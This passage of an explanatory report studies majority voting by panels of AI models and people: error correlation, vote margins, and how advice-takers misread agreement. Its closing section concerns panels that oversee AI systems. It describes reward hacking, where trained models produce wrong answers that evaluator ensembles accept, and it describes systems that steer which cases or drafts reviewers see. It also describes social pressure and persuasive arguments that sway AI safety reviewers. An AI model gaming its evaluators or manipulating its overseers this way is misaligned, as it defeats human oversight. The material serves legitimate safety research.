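Repeated answers from one model were nearly identical, with a median latent correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers instead of one made almost no difference. Between openly available models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. These averages exclude pairs in which one model approved or rejected nearly everything, because such votes provide too little information to estimate the correlation.

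The correlations also vary widely around their averages. For models with competence 0.8, a very large panel would make 21 percent as many errors as a single model if the correlation were at the 5th percentile of those Li and Hai measured between model families, and 90 percent as many if it were at the 95th. The choice of models can therefore matter a great deal even when the average correlation is high.

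Li and Hai then asked how many approvals a panel should require when wrongly approving an item and wrongly rejecting one are not equally harmful. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items and tested the resulting quotas on the other half. They calculated loss as the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items approved, with the second share weighted by the harm of a wrong approval relative to a wrong rejection, and multiplied the total by 100.

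| Way of setting the quota | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Suited to the costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Suited to the costs and the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Taking the costs into account reduced the loss by 7.75, and adding the correlations reduced it by another 1.73. The first step therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement, and it requires knowing only how often each model approves good and bad items, not how the models' errors overlap. The correlations mattered more for predicting how well a panel would do. Predictions that assumed independence explained 84 percent of the variation in loss across panels and quotas, while those that used the correlations explained 97 percent.

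### The average member and the best member

Whether voting seems to help depends on whether it is compared with the best model or the average one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote answered 84.3 percent correctly, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly. The researchers concluded that voting does not help. But the average model answered only 74.6 percent correctly, and the majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models.

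Independent voters with the same accuracies would have reached a correct majority more than 98 percent of the time. The models did so less often because they made the same mistakes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

The test itself caused some of the shared errors. Of the ten hardest questions, two were about a government resolution whose text the models had not received, one was about a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. A faulty answer key also creates apparent shared errors, because it marks every model that answers correctly as wrong.

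*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small models, given the right answer for comparison, could judge whether solutions to problems were correct. The researchers formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent. Even this tiny difference overstates the jury's advantage, because the researchers picked the best of the ten juries after seeing the results. A jury of three independent judges as accurate as that jury's members would have been right about 97 percent of the time.

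The table compares these panels with the three set-ups of a single model that sorted speakers at city council meetings.

| Panel | Average member | Best member | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Manrique and colleagues, fifteen models | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Laddha and colleagues, best jury of three | 89.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, three set-ups | 85.5% | 86.7% | 87.7% |

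In every row the majority is more accurate than the average member. It is clearly less accurate than the best member only in the study of Colombian law, where the members' accuracy ranged from 58 to 91 percent. One would expect this when a panel gives strong and weak voters equal weight. The majority's one-point lead in the city council study was not statistically significant.

Whether to compare a panel with its best member or its average member depends on what the person taking advice knows. Someone who has a set of similar questions with known answers can use it to identify the best model and consult that one. Without such a set, the realistic alternative to voting is to pick a model and hope it is good. Kohli uses this distinction to explain why Pat Verga and colleagues reached a more favorable verdict on panels of small models in 2024, since in his reading they compared those panels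 with the average judge.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares the consensus of different models with the consensus of repeated answers from one model. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, consensus among three different models was 16.7 percentage points more accurate than consensus among three answers from one model, averaged over the models. The advantage was 13.3 points with two models and 12.5 with four. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so 16.7 points amounts to five problems. On the 2025 edition and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, panels of different models ranged from 0.8 points worse to 3.6 points better. At least on some tests, asking several different models works better than asking one model several times, but these comparisons don't show whether a panel beats the best model asked once.

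### Debate among models

Laddha and colleagues also let judges discuss their verdicts. Three judges first decided independently, then read and criticized one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority verdict stood.

In every configuration tested, debate was less accurate than the strongest participating judge alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B with different amounts of randomness had the highest accuracy after debate, at 87.0 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for the same model alone. Copies of Phi-4-mini lost 0.7 percentage points, and the best debate among different models ended 3.3 points below its strongest member.

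The results for copies of the same model are more informative, because the loss of accuracy cannot come from combining a strong model with weaker ones. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to exchange, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that was right. They tested only one procedure and yes/no judgments, and other researchers have found that debate can improve evaluations of open-ended answers.

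### Choosing models from different developers

A common remedy for shared errors is to take each model from a different developer. Several studies report the error correlation for pairs within a family and across families:

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, mixed tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
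| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The differences are small, and Li and Hai could not distinguish the effect of family from zero after adjusting for capability and task. Turkmen and colleagues found a larger gap on medical questions, so the benefit probably varies with the models and the subject. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

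Even a noticeable drop in correlation may prevent few joint errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 openly available models from five families judge whether claims were true or false. Besides using the models' written answers, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model represents a claim as true.

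With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

The formula for joint errors explains how this can happen. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, the share that both accept is 9.8 percent at a correlation of 0.36, 8.2 percent at 0.26, and 4 percent if their errors are independent. Switching to a slightly less accurate partner can easily cancel the gain from lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so measuring a specific pair is much more informative than knowing who built the models.

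Models with different designs may still make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with recent, inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, while the language models reason before they answer. All of them graded essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria.

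Rao and Callison-Burch selected the 84 grades on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong grade in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96 percent. To account for habits such as strict grading, the researchers also looked at other texts that had the same correct grade on the same criterion. The models gave those texts the same wrong grade about half the time. The developers' more expensive models repeated Jev's errors almost as often, and juries of these judges did not reliably beat their most accurate member.

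### Questions that defeat every model

Correlations between pairs can understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, among them the models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Any method that chooses among the models' answers must be wrong on those 17, including majority voting, weighted voting and sending each question to one model.

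With the average latent correlation of 0.78, the shared-factor model predicts that all 67 will fail together on 2.1 percent of problems. A version with a separate correlation for every pair predicts 2.3 percent. Mistakenly using the ordinary error correlation of 0.53 instead would give 0.16 percent. All 67 failed together on only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain, but Chen's entire 95 percent interval, 3.0 to 8.1 percent, is above these predictions.

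Chen's explanation is that all the models get certain problems wrong, rather than each being somewhat more likely to err on them. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern in the data.

Even when at least one model was right, it was difficult to tell which one to trust. Among 15 models on MMLU-Pro, the best answered 85 percent of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 97 percent. On an easier mix of tests, Chen tried four methods of predicting from the question which model would answer it correctly. None was meaningfully more accurate than always using the best model.

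### How people compare

Comparable figures for people are scarce because few groups of people have all answered the same thousands of questions. Kohli estimates that ten human labelers are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test, while the nine models are worth 2.2 to 2.5. These estimates imply an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between models.

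The comparison favors people because the correct label was whichever one most of the hundred labelers had chosen. The majority of labelers was therefore right on every question, while the majority of the models could easily be wrong. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most, and on average 35 percent of people had chosen the models' answer. Kohli also drew the ten human labels at random from the hundred, which simulates ten interchangeable strangers. Colleagues with the same training could have much more in common.

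Rao and Callison-Burch also compared agreement among models with agreement among people, using six of their tests in which several people had graded each text. They scored agreement from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, and counted larger disagreements more heavily. On five of the six tests, the models agreed with one another more than a typical person agreed with the average of the other people. For whole dialogues, agreement was 0.61 for the models and 0.29 for people. The exception was learner essays, where it was 0.38 for the models and 0.50 for people.

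Low agreement can mean that people are careless or apply different standards. Either makes a person a worse adviser, but a vote removes careless errors because different people make them on different questions.

Studies of doctors are closer to what happens when someone consults experts. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, combined diagnoses of breast and skin cancer that doctors had made separately. A group's pooled judgment was better than its best doctor's when the members were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. Outperforming the best member is harder than outperforming the average member, and panels of AI models have rarely done it.

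In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians*, Barnett and colleagues (2019) pooled ranked lists of possible diagnoses from doctors and medical students on an online platform. Individuals had the correct diagnosis in their top three 62.5 percent of the time, and groups of nine did 85.6 percent of the time. This gain is much larger than that of Kohli's nine models over their average member. But a case can have dozens of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers are more spread out than they are among three labels, and ranked lists contain more information than single votes.

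A majority vote among people can be more accurate than one among AI models, even if each person is less accurate, when people's errors are more independent and the panels are large enough. Suppose people are right 70 percent of the time with a latent correlation of 0.2, and AI models are right 80 percent of the time with a latent correlation of 0.6. Under the shared-factor model, a majority of nine people is right 82 percent of the time and a majority of nine AI models 85 percent. With very large panels, the figures are 88 percent for people and 86 percent for AI models.

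## What agreement and disagreement tell the person taking advice

Majority accuracy is an average over every way a panel's votes might split. A patient who has consulted fourteen doctors sees only one split, and a majority of eight to six deserves less trust than one of thirteen to one. How much less depends on how the doctors' errors are related.

### The margin formula

Suppose *h* voters choose one option and a smaller number *k* choose the other. Their errors are independent given the state, each voter has competence *p* in both states, and the options were equally likely before anyone voted. As before, each vote for an option multiplies the odds that it is correct by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against it divides them by the same number, which gives

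$$\text{odds that the majority is right}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}$$

Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so the odds that the majority is right depend on the margin *h* − *k*, not the size of the panel. At competence 0.7, a vote of eight to six gives odds of (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.845. Two doctors who agreed would give the same odds. Before the vote, the patient could expect the majority of a fourteen-doctor panel to be right 93.8 percent of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. Sasahara and colleagues point out that someone who trusts the majority less after a narrow vote may therefore be judging it correctly.

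Condorcet already had the formula that relates a jury's margin to the probability that its verdict is right. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 for guilt with one that votes 507 to 493. The larger jury's verdict is more likely to be right, because its margin is 14 votes and the smaller jury's is 12. If each juror has a 0.6 probability of being right, the probabilities are 99.7 percent for the larger jury and 99.2 percent for the smaller one.

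Few people would trust the divided jury more, with good reason. If the defendant is guilty, a thousand independent jurors with competence 0.6 should cast about 600 votes for guilt, and they would cast 507 or fewer about twice in a billion trials. Anyone who saw such a vote should doubt that the jurors were independent and had competence 0.6, rather than trust the formula's answer.

If one option was more likely from the start, its prior odds multiply the result. List calculates the margin needed to be 99 percent sure of a hypothesis, such as guilt or a disease:

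| Competence | Prior probability 1/2 | Prior probability 1/100 | Prior probability 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 115 | 230 | 288 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 23 | 29 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

For a rare disease and doctors with competence 0.6, a panel of 29 must vote unanimously to reach the required margin of 29 votes, while a panel of 600 needs only 315 votes in favor.

List also shows that if voters recognize one state better than the other, the margin alone does not determine how likely the majority is to be right. In the pandemic example, each pair of opposite signals is evidence of low risk. If everyone votes sincerely, a vote of two to none for "high" makes high risk 84 percent likely, but a vote of eight to six makes it only 1.4 percent likely.

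Using the formula also requires knowing the voters' competence on the case at hand. In a misleading case where competence is 0.3, votes split eight to six exactly as often as in a case where it is 0.7, so the person taking advice cannot tell from the size of the split that the majority is probably wrong.

### When unanimity weakens a conclusion

When voters are independent, each additional vote for an option makes that option more likely to be correct. This can stop being true if there is even a small chance that a single fault affects all the votes.

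Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, illustrate this with police line-ups. From an earlier experiment they estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. But suppose 1 percent of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty, the probabilities after a run of unanimous identifications are as follows:

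| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Guilty, if no line-up is ever biased | Guilty, if 1% are biased | Line-up was biased, if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 3% |
| 2 | 94% | 92% | 5% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 59% | 83% |

The first few identifications mainly reduce the probability that the suspect is innocent and the line-up fair. After three, that combination is very unlikely. Further identifications then mainly raise the probability of bias, because each is 1.7 times as likely in a biased line-up as in a fair one with a guilty suspect. Identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence about guilt, so the probability of guilt falls back toward its initial 50 percent.

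Disagreement can therefore be reassuring. If six out of ten witnesses picked the suspect, the probability of guilt would be 99.7 percent, compared with 59 percent if all ten did. A fair line-up with a guilty suspect would be expected to produce about six identifications, whereas a biased one would rarely produce so few.

Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in a unanimous identification peaks at five witnesses, and ten witnesses who agree are less convincing than three.

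Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that the Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, had to acquit a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. They assume that a judge votes to condemn 75 percent of guilty defendants and 14 percent of innocent ones, or 95 percent of both when the proceedings are biased. If 1 percent of trials are biased, a vote of 23 to 0 makes guilt 59 percent likely, 22 to 1 makes it 79 percent likely, and 21 to 2 makes it 95 percent likely. These figures ignore discussion among the judges. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that sentencing must wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points in the defendant's favor.

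The result depends on what kind of fault is possible. Unanimity suggests a fault only if voters agree more readily when the fault is present than when they are right. For example, if witnesses picked out guilty suspects 95 percent of the time in a fair line-up, further agreement would be evidence against a fault that produced identifications only 90 percent of the time. If a fault makes voters less accurate without making their votes worthless, confidence falls at first as more voters agree but later rises again, because enough weak signals together are still strong evidence.

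In the shared-factor model, where common causes make cases easier or harder by degrees, agreement among a larger unanimous panel is always stronger evidence than agreement among a smaller one, but not by much. With competence 0.7 and a latent correlation of 0.5, three voters who agree are right 82 percent of the time, and fourteen who agree are right 93 percent of the time. Three independent voters of the same competence who agree are also right 93 percent of the time.

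### Why good panels often split

People may also take disagreement as a sign that something has gone wrong, when it is what good advisers normally produce. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often a panel of independent, equally competent advisers visibly splits, which they define as at least two votes on each side. They leave out the lone dissenter because a single adviser's mistake is enough to cause one. For a panel of *n* ≥ 4 advisers, the probability of a visible split is

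$$1-(1-p)^{n-1}(np+1-p)-p^{\,n-1}\bigl(n(1-p)+p\bigr)$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both approach zero as the panel grows, so a large panel almost always has at least two advisers on each side. With twenty advisers of competence 0.9, such a split occurs 61 percent of the time, even though the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time.

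As a panel grows, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities if the advisers' competence, *p*, is below 0.8, but never if it is 0.8 or above. In a large panel, each additional adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly *p* and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). These factors are equal at 0.8, and below that the chance of near-unanimity shrinks faster. A split first becomes at least as likely as a correct majority with 6 advisers at competence 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75.

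These panel sizes are not a reason to stop adding advisers, because the majority keeps becoming more accurate beyond them. A split and a correct majority usually occur together, as they do 89 percent of the time with fourteen advisers at competence 0.7. The sizes also depend on how ties are counted and how competence varies across questions. If a tie counts as a failure instead of going to a coin toss, the panel size of 14 falls to 10. If competence is 0.51 on half of the questions and 0.89 on the other half, the average is still 0.7, but fourteen advisers produce correct majorities more often than splits.

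Sasahara and colleagues suggest that frequent splits could make users distrust correct majorities, and that systems should tell users how much disagreement to expect. They used a mathematical model and simulations, with no data on users, and left their assumptions about how people react to disagreement for others to test.

### How people read correlated advice

Experiments on the opposite problem, agreement that comes from a shared source, show that many people count the same evidence more than once.

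In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants to estimate an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows A's estimate and the average of A and B can work out B's.

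In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because each of the last three numbers is itself an average that includes A's high estimate of 12. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of ten tasks, the groups' answers differed significantly in the direction expected from double counting.

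Enke and Zimmermann scored answers on a scale from 0, for someone who allows fully for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignores it. Seeing the averages instead of the separate estimates raised the score by 0.38. Most people who saw the averages scored close to 0 or 1. Their median score was 0.68, compared with 0.05 for those who saw the separate estimates, according to the online appendix. The mistake cost participants about €2.70, almost half of what they typically earned for accuracy. Tripling the payments made them spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the error.

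The error essentially disappeared when there were only two computers and participants saw one estimate and one average. It returned, with scores 0.34 higher, when participants saw four messages built from the same two estimates. The calculation was no harder, so arithmetic was not the main difficulty. Scores fell by 0.25 when people were given some tasks with overlapping messages and some without, and were told which was which. This suggests that a short list of advisers' shared sources could help someone interpret their advice. Real advisers are harder to interpret than these computers because nobody tells the patient exactly how much of the doctors' evidence overlaps.

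Sebastian Fehrler, Anna Hochleitner and Moritz Janas ran an experiment to test whether people recognize that unanimity can be misleading. According to the plan they registered before collecting data, *Too Good to be True* (2020), participants had to decide whether the hidden state was red or blue, which were equally likely. They had three signals, each normally right 60 percent of the time. But in one of the states, for example red, there was a 50 percent chance that all three signals would show the wrong color.

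Three blue signals then make red 71 percent likely. Two blue signals and a red one make blue 75 percent likely, because a red signal rules out that all three were set to blue. Even two red signals and one blue make blue 57 percent likely, for the same reason. Someone who understood this would be right 68 percent of the time, while someone who always followed the majority would be right 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

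The plan called for 100 participants in each version where people decided alone and 300 in each version where they decided in groups of three. Each group member would get one signal, and the group would take a straw poll before voting. The published article, *Too Good to Be True* (2026), reports that performance was poor overall and that groups were about as accurate as individuals, so talking to others who faced the same problem did little to correct the error.

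Groups whose members had different preferences were more honest with each other when their signals were dependent than when the signals were independent. A lie can backfire in this setting because a false report of a blue signal moves the group toward blue if the other two members have red signals, but toward red if both have blue signals.

### Splits, lone dissents and unanimous votes

The same vote can justify very different degrees of confidence. The table gives the probability that "yes" is correct after most of nine voters, each with competence 0.7, have voted "yes". In the last column, the voters' errors are independent except in 1 percent of cases, when a fault makes each of them vote "yes" with probability 0.95, whatever the truth.

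| Vote for "yes" | Independent errors | Latent correlation 0.5 | Rare shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | above 99.9% | 91% | 88% |
| 8 to 1 | 99.7% | 82% | 98% |
| 7 to 2 | 98.6% | 73% | 98% |
| 5 to 4 | 70% | 55% | 70% |

A narrow split is weak evidence whether or not the voters' errors are independent, so the person taking advice should treat the question as nearly open and look for more evidence. A wider split is harder to interpret because its strength depends on how independent the errors are. A vote of seven to two strongly supports the majority if errors are independent, despite the two dissenters, but it is barely better than one voter's opinion if the voters have much in common.

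A majority also needs a larger lead when its error would be especially harmful. If missing a tumor is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up test, a patient should have the test when nine independent doctors, each with competence 0.7, vote seven to two against a tumor, but can skip it if the vote is eight to one. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that a system that reports a single combined answer should still show any minority warning of a serious risk.

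A lone dissent lowers confidence in the majority if errors are independent or if a shared factor varies by degrees. It raises confidence if the main worry is a fault that would make everyone agree. The source of the dissenter's opinion also matters. If eight doctors relied on the same radiologist's report and the ninth examined the scan, the vote is closer to one against one than to eight against one. If all nine relied on the report and the dissenter was just tired, the dissent means little.

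How much a unanimous vote proves depends on how often the panel is unanimously wrong. With fourteen voters at competence 0.7, this happens about once in twenty million questions if errors are independent. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, it happens about once in 2,000 questions if the latent correlation is 0.2 and once in 66 if it is 0.5. The person taking advice cannot tell from the vote alone which figure applies, but can find out from a record of past questions with known answers, sorted by how the panel voted. In Kohli's study, for example, nine AI models were right on 90.9 percent of the questions on which they all agreed.

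Even without known answers, the person taking advice can check whether the panel splits as often as independent voters would. Fourteen independent voters with competence 0.7 should visibly split on 95 percent of questions. In the simulations, the figure fell to about 82 percent at a latent correlation of 0.2 and 63 percent at 0.5. Too few splits are only a warning sign of correlation, because a panel that finds some questions very easy will also split less often. A normal number of splits doesn't prove independence either, because some correlated panels split more often than independent ones.

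The timing of agreement also matters. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) examined AI judges that gave a verdict, saw the other judges' verdicts and reasoning, and then judged again. Before this exchange, the judges were unanimous on 43.2 percent of 280 items. When the researchers instead asked each judge to reconsider carefully without seeing the others' answers, unanimity rose to 83.6 percent. This increase was about four fifths of the one the full exchange produced. When the researchers showed the judges random verdicts and presented them as their peers', 89.5 percent of the changed verdicts moved toward the ones shown. Someone who sees only the final vote could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

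## What the conditions imply for panels that oversee AI systems

Suppose an AI system writes software, and a panel of people or other AI models must approve each change before it takes effect. Condorcet's theorem seems to apply because the panel gives yes/no judgments. It also seems to apply if the system asks the panel for advice and follows the majority. But unlike the things being judged in the earlier examples, an AI system affects which cases the voters see, because it writes the proposals and often determines when to submit one.

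### When the system affects which cases the panel sees

A voter's competence is an average over cases, so it changes when the mix of cases changes. In the earlier example of a panel that sometimes faces misleading evidence, specific competence was 0.8 in 80 percent of cases and 0.2 in the other 20 percent. Suppose every misleading case still reaches the panel, but only one in six of the others does. The misleading share is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/6), or 60 percent. The panel is now wrong more often than right, even though the voters judge each case as well as before.

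| Share of misleading cases | One voter | Nine voters | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 40% | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 32% | 21% | 20% |

If *m* is the misleading share, and a panel of *n* voters is right with probability *a*ₙ in the other cases, its advantage over one voter is

$$(a_n-a_1)(1-2m)$$

The first factor is positive for any odd panel of three or more, so the sign depends only on *m*. When *m* is above one half, a specific competence of 0.2 is more common than one of 0.8. This violates the condition of Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, and enlarging the panel always makes it less accurate. Anyone who knew this could reverse the panel's decisions and be right 60 percent of the time. But the votes look the same at any value of *m*, so only a record of correct answers would reveal the problem.

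Selection of this kind doesn't require intent. A system might settle the clear questions itself and refer only the doubtful ones to the panel, in which case the panel's record on all questions overstates its accuracy on those referred to it. Or the system might redraft a proposal until the panel approves it. Suppose 5 percent of its drafts are sound, 2 percent contain a flaw that the panel always misses, and the rest contain flaws that the panel always catches. The panel judges 98 percent of drafts correctly, but two in seven of the drafts it approves are flawed.

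*Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) models a similar situation in which voters know about the selection. A chairperson chooses what to investigate, sees the result privately, decides whether to propose a project, and then sends messages to the voters. If she can send each voter a different private message, voters learn nothing useful from the messages beyond the fact that she made a proposal, because she would always send each voter whatever was most likely to win approval. The model is about incentives and doesn't measure accuracy, but it shows that a careful voter should consider how often a proposal like this one would have come before the panel if it were bad.

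### Training against several evaluators

Training can select cases much more strongly than redrafting can. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, training makes those answers more common. The score then rises while quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking. A natural defense is to average the scores of several reward models, hoping they make different mistakes.

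*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that averaging reward models worked better than using a single one, and better still if the models differed from the start of their training rather than only in the last stage, when developers adapt a general model to scoring. Some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the reward models made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for averaging reward models that have no systematic bias, but notes that models built on the same base model may not meet this condition.

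Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much a search can exploit the errors that remain. They also cite early experiments by Thomas Coste and colleagues in which averaging reduced reward hacking. In their model, each evaluator's score is the answer's true quality plus an error with variance *σ*², and any two evaluators' errors have correlation *r*. A system produces *K* answers to a question and submits the one with the highest average score from *n* evaluators. Leaving aside any bias that affects all answers to the question equally, the expected amount by which the average score overstates that answer's quality is at most

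$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},\qquad v=\frac{\sigma^2[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

The variance *v* has the same form as the variance of the share of correct votes in a correlated panel. With *σ* = 1, *r* = 0.5 and 32 answers to choose from, the bound is 2.63 for one evaluator, 2.08 for four and 1.86 for an unlimited number. A wider search can cancel the entire gain from averaging, since the bound for an unlimited number of evaluators returns to 2.63 if the system can choose from 1,024 answers.

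Disagreement among the evaluators doesn't reveal the error they share. Suppose they all overrate long answers by the same amount. Their scores would be the same as if long answers really were that much better, so no one can tell the two cases apart from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general.

They also tested five evaluators on 120 school mathematics problems. A small model that was rarely right wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one of the 32 was correct for 44 problems. Choosing by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and using the best single evaluator gave one for 9, a difference that could easily be chance. The five together gained 2.8 percentage points over a typical single evaluator. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

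Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, come closest to showing the effect of selection directly. They trained a small model on school mathematics without showing it the answers. The reward was an evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model's solution was correct. Accuracy at first rose from about 30 percent to more than 90. When they kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted.

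Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. One of the four was the model in training, but the other three were separate models that stayed fixed, and most of the evaluators still came to endorse the same wrong solutions. Showing the evaluator the correct answers to some of the problems did prevent the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10 percent of the problems and fell only slightly with answers to 1 percent. The experiment covered small models and one kind of problem, in which a correct answer is easy to recognize once someone supplies it.

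### Influence as a common cause

An AI system can also influence how the panel overseeing it judges cases. If every member reads the same argument from the system, that argument is a common cause of their votes. If the argument is wrong and persuasive enough, it turns an ordinary case into a misleading one, where each member is more likely to vote wrongly than correctly.

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) measured such an effect on a panel of six openly available models that checked texts for unsafe content. The panel flagged a text if at least four members did. Before their final judgment, the members all saw the same message, in which six invented colleagues either all abstained or all gave the wrong label. The table gives the share of harmless texts that reviewers wrongly flagged.

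| What the reviewers saw | Average reviewer | Panel | Panel, if errors were independent at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six colleagues who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six colleagues who gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the panel makes fewer false alarms than its average member, though in the second this is partly because a three-to-three tie left a text unflagged. In the third, voting removes the few remaining correct judgments. The last column shows that the reviewers' errors were nearly independent given the message, so no further correlation is needed to explain the panel's failure. The panel failed because most of the reviewers were wrong. Dietrich described this situation, in which holding the common causes fixed satisfies the theorem's independence condition but violates its competence condition.

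The same kind of message did much less damage on harmful texts. It raised the average reviewer's rate of missed harm from 8.2 to 22.1 percent, but the panel's rate only from 6.3 to 7.7 percent. Most reviewers were still right, so they could outvote those who were wrong.

Outside influence can make AI reviewers too lenient as well as too cautious. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and added cues that contradicted their verdicts. On four of five datasets, cues pointing to failure overturned correct verdicts more often than cues pointing to success, in one case 53 percent versus 14 percent. On the fifth, cues pointing to success overturned more, 36 percent versus 21 percent. The influence doesn't have to be deliberate. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), ordinary plausible explanations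 shifted AI judges' verdicts by about as much on average as explanations written to persuade.

### When every human reviewer uses the same assistant

Human reviewers may also share a cause of error if they all consult the same AI assistant. The opinion-leader model illustrates the possible effect, with the assistant as the leader. Suppose nine reviewers are each right 75 percent of the time on their own, and the assistant is right 90 percent of the time.

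| Probability of adopting the assistant's answer | One reviewer | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 95.1% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 95.6% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 90.1% |

As reviewers rely more on the assistant, each becomes more accurate, but the panel soon becomes less accurate. Above the copying threshold, one third here, the panel tends to repeat the assistant's mistakes. An organization that tested the assistant with one reviewer at a time would see only the improvement in the middle column.

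People follow wrong advice from AI. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a review of how researchers evaluate language models, cites several experiments (2025) in which people who saw a model's answer before judging for themselves were more likely to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compiled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Its estimates imply that advice made people about 5.5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The advice helped overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. But if advice shifts everyone's judgment of a case in the same way, their errors become correlated. The study did not measure this correlation.

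### Panels of people and AI

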